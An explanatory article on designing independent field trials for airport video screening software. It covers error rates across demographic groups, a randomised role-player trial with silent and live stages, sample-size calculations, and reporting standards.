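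An agency should keep the software version, threshold and camera settings fixed, and retest after any change that could affect the scores. An evaluator could run each update of an emotion recognition system on stored recordings instead of repeating a whole trial, much as the laboratory tested the Corsight software on footage nearly four years old. Vendors must not have access to the stored recordings, because they could adjust their software to perform well on them.

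The tool also has to perform consistently across cameras and lighting. At the same threshold, the Corsight software recognised volunteers on 84 per cent of their walks on one day in Oxford Street and 93 per cent on another at Piccadilly Circus. This range was slightly wider than that between demographic groups, although the mix of volunteers also differed from day to day. All five test days were bright and sunny. Oswald and colleagues criticise the laboratory's evaluations for omitting rain, severe weather, extreme light and different camera versions.

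Agencies also need error rates for each group at the threshold they will use. In the test of the Police National Database software, one threshold produced false matches in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women. A stricter threshold eliminated the false matches, but the software then correctly identified only 87 per cent of Black people, compared with 98 per cent of Asian people. The laboratory compared groups only by sex, age and ethnicity. A trial of emotion recognition would also have to include disability, which can change the movements that the software scores.

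Finally, an agency needs evidence about how guards respond to flags. The National Physical Laboratory tested only the software, not operators' decisions. A guard who trusts an inaccurate system will search people it flagged wrongly, and an accurate system doesn't help if guards ignore it. In the airport example, where only one flag in 560 is right, a guard may at first find something suspicious about everyone the system flags, then stop taking it seriously after several hundred false alarms.

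In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) examined how errors by decision aids affect how well airport security screeners check baggage. An agency buying a video system needs the same kind of study for flags about people, using its own guards and its own instructions for handling a flag.

### A trial at an airport

Researchers have already run a randomised trial of passenger screening in working airports. *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening* (Dando and Ormerod, 2020) summarises the trial, in which 204 people had an incentive to get through security while giving untruthful answers. Over eight months, mock passengers numbered about one for every 1,000 real ones. Inside Science reports that the mock passengers had fake documents and cover stories. Agents using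 a new conversational interview caught 66 per cent of them, while agents looking for suspicious behaviour caught less than 5 per cent.

That trial tested whether interviews, not software, could detect lies told to an agent. A video trial would need to correct two of its weaknesses. The researchers were not independent evaluators, because they market the interview method through a company, as Ormerod and Dando (2015) disclose in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*. Science News' *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* also reports that agents flagged a fraction of 1 per cent of real passengers, but nobody knows how many of those passengers were lying.

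In an adequate trial of video software, an evaluator who gains nothing from a sale would first write and publish a plan. The trial could test whether the software flags people trying to carry a concealed replica weapon or inert bomb through the checkpoint. The evaluator would fix the software version, camera settings, threshold and pass marks before seeing any results. Otherwise the vendor could try several thresholds on the trial data and report only the one that gave the best results.

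The evaluator would then recruit 600 role-players to carry these items, half for a silent stage and half for a live one. Another 300 volunteers would walk through with ordinary bags during the silent stage, knowing that researchers were studying them but with nothing to hide. If the software flagged these volunteers as often as the armed role-players, it would probably be reacting to the strain of taking part in an experiment. *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment*, a research review, describes a study in which human observers struggled with a similar task, telling whether someone was hiding a firearm, an unstable device or a handkerchief.

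Role-players would earn a bonus for getting through and lose it if guards caught them. Some would wear heart-rate monitors so the evaluator could check whether the task made them tense. Some should look down at their phones as they approach the camera, which the National Physical Laboratory asked its volunteers not to do, and others should practise with the software beforehand.

Senior security staff and the airport police would know about the trial, but the checkpoint guards would not know who the role-players were. After the checkpoint, the role-players would turn round and leave, as the mock passengers did in the earlier trial, according to the University of Wolverhampton's *New airport security screening method more than 20 times as successful*.

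#### The silent stage

In the silent stage, the software would score everyone who passed, but nobody at the checkpoint would see the results, so the flags could not affect whom the guards searched. The evaluator would calculate sensitivity from the armed role-players and the false positive rate from the ordinary travellers.

Comparing the software with random selection needs no separate experiment at this stage. Choosing 5 per cent of people at random would catch about 5 per cent of the role-players, so software that flags 5 per cent of ordinary travellers has to catch a clearly larger share of the role-players.

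#### The live stage

Guards would act on the flags only in the live stage. The evaluator would assign each shift at random to one of three conditions, with the same number of stops in each:

- In unaided shifts, the guards choose whom to stop.
- In software shifts, a screen shows them the people the system has flagged.
- In random shifts, an identical screen shows people chosen by a random number generator.

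The guards would not know whether the software or the generator was choosing. The National Research Council suggested a similar comparison for the polygraph, between real and bogus examinations, in which neither the examiner nor the examinee would know that the output might be bogus.

After talking to each person stopped, the guard would record whether they would search that person or let them go. The guard would then search everyone in the same way, whatever the decision. This records the guard's judgement before the guard knows what the search will find, and avoids the uneven searches that may have biased the SPOT study.

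The result that matters to the airport is the share of armed role-players whom the guards stop and decide to search. If the software flagged 90 of 100 role-players but the guards let 30 of them go after a conversation, the airport would have found 60. If guards also trusted random flags, they would decide to search many people selected only by chance, and the evaluator could compare that number with the number they decided to search on unaided shifts.

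#### Access and publication

Evaluators need full access to the software, the scores and the raw data. After GAO recommended in 2010 that an independent panel review the government's SPOT study, the Department of Homeland Security convened 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals for one day in 2011. According to GAO, they did not receive detailed information about the behavioural signs, the data or the full final report, and several said these restrictions hampered their work.

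A validation study of a video screening tool could follow medicine's standard for reporting the accuracy of diagnostic tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every such report should include. For example, researchers should state whether they chose the threshold in advance, whether the people reading the test knew the true diagnosis, and how they treated unclear results. In a screening trial, the subjects would be travellers instead of patients, and a search would take the place of the diagnosis.

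Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended the STARD checklist to AI. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, a review of such checklists, notes that the added items make STARD-AI longer and perhaps harder to adopt, and that AI may develop faster than the guideline. A reporting checklist also sets no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could follow every item while reporting that its software does not work.

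Without publication, even regulators may not learn of a problem. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, said it had only just learned of bias in the Police National Database software, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. An airport could publish error rates, sample sizes and results for each group while keeping some details of its checkpoint secret.

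### How many people the trial needs

If the software's true false positive rate is *f*, the chance that it flags none of *n* innocent people is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *f* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For small rates, this gives a simple rule:

Upper limit ≈ 3/*n*

If the tool flags none of 3,000 innocent people, an evaluator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its false-flag rate is below 0.1 per cent.

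Allowing no errors is a severe requirement. Software with a true false-positive rate of 0.05 per cent is well within the limit, but it would have only about a 22 per cent chance of screening 3,000 people without a false flag. With a larger sample, the software could make a few errors and still pass.

| False flags observed | Innocent people needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
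| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

A busy airport can supply these numbers within a day. So few ordinary travellers carry a bomb or hidden gun that the evaluator can count nearly all of them as innocent without searching them. This would not work for more common contraband, such as illegal drugs.

The figures count different people because errors tend to recur with the same person. At the threshold described earlier, and with a watchlist of about 180,000 photographs, the Corsight software raised seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 walks. Only three volunteers triggered them, and the National Physical Laboratory's averages imply that one woman accounted for five. Filming 300 volunteers ten times each therefore provides much weaker evidence than filming 3,000 people once.

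The same rule applies within each group. To show a false-alert rate below 0.1 per cent for each of six groups, the evaluator would need at least 3,000 people per group, or 18,000 in all. The Corsight test included 60 Black women. Even if none of them had set off a false alert, the true rate for Black women could still have been as high as 5 per cent. A finding of "no statistically significant difference" between small groups is therefore weak evidence that a system treats them equally. The laboratory notes that seven alerts were too few to reveal differences.

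Sensitivity is more expensive to measure because every observation requires a role-player. If the software caught 27 of 30, its observed sensitivity would be 90 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 97 per cent. Catching 270 of 300 would narrow the range to between 86 and 93 per cent. If those 300 role-players were divided equally among six groups, each group would have 50, and catching 45 of them would leave a range of 79 to 96 per cent. The trial could detect a serious failure for one group, but not a modest difference between groups.

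Role-players also have to be rare in the live stage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners detect a smaller share of threats when threats seldom appear. Guards who met a role-player every few minutes would stay unusually alert, so the trial would overstate how well they normally perform. With 100 role-players in each condition and one for every 1,000 travellers, as in the interview trial, each condition would need 100,000 travellers. If guards stopped 5 per cent of them for 13 minutes each, the three conditions together would take about 3,250 hours of staff time.

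### What role-players can and cannot show

A trial that waited for real attackers would take too long. If one traveller in 100 million were an attacker, it would take about 30 billion journeys to observe 300 attackers, or roughly 46 years of traffic at the 176 airports in the SPOT programme. Real threats are also rare in baggage screening, so many airports project pictures of bombs, guns and knives onto real X-ray images and record whether the screener notices them. The pictures also give screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

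A projected picture of a gun looks like a real gun, but a role-player may not show the emotions of a real attacker. The role-player knows that the weapon is harmless and that being caught means losing a bonus, not prison or death. A real attacker may be more frightened, and so easier to detect. Another may be harder to detect because they have trained for months, taken a sedative or feel calm. Nobody knows which kind is more common, so researchers cannot tell whether to adjust the measured sensitivity up or down.

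Varying the bonus would help a little. If the software detected more role-players when they had more to lose, that would be some reason to expect it to do better with attackers, though even a large bonus would not match the stakes of a real attack. If the test succeeds, the vendor's marketing should say that the software "detects role-players carrying concealed weapons", because that is what the test would have shown.

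The false positive rate does not have this weakness, because it can be measured on real travellers. An evaluator can therefore calculate a best case before recruiting any role-players, by assuming that the software catches every attacker. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, with one attacker in 100 million travellers, it would still flag about 100,000 innocent people for each attacker. An agency that finds this unacceptable can end the evaluation after a few days of silent filming, without paying for role-players.

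### Whether any tool could pass

Vendors and agencies can object that these demands would block every tool, including useful ones, and hold software to a standard that human screeners have never met. The Transportation Security Administration said in a government audit, quoted by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, that nobody had ever rigorously validated any other large screening programme based on behaviour and appearance. A trial also takes months, during which attackers may change their methods and the vendor may release several new versions.

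The delay is a real drawback, and retesting on stored footage removes only part of it. But other tools have passed demanding tests. The interview method caught most of the mock passengers in working airports. Face matching has been tested repeatedly with planted volunteers, and police have used the results to choose their settings. Biometric Update reported that Essex Police paused its live face matching after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) explains that two later studies, covering a range of thresholds, informed the force's decisions. Software that outlines a suspected gun on the screen could also pass, because a search would show whether the gun was there.

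A field trial costs little compared with a failed programme. Ormerod and Dando put the cost of theirs at $500,000, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the $900 million spent on SPOT. A trial ten times as expensive would still have cost only about half of 1 per cent of that sum.

The standard can also depend on what happens after a flag. An airport that already searches 5 per cent of travellers at random needs to show only that the software finds more weapons in the same number of searches and does not repeatedly select the same innocent people. A tool of modest accuracy might meet that standard. The lack of evidence about human screeners is a reason to include them in the trial and measure how well they do on shifts without the software.

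The objection is correct about software sold as a detector of hostile intent. The vendor cannot measure its sensitivity, because no ethical trial can include people who really mean to attack. The vendor could still enter the same software in the trial as a detector of concealed weapons.
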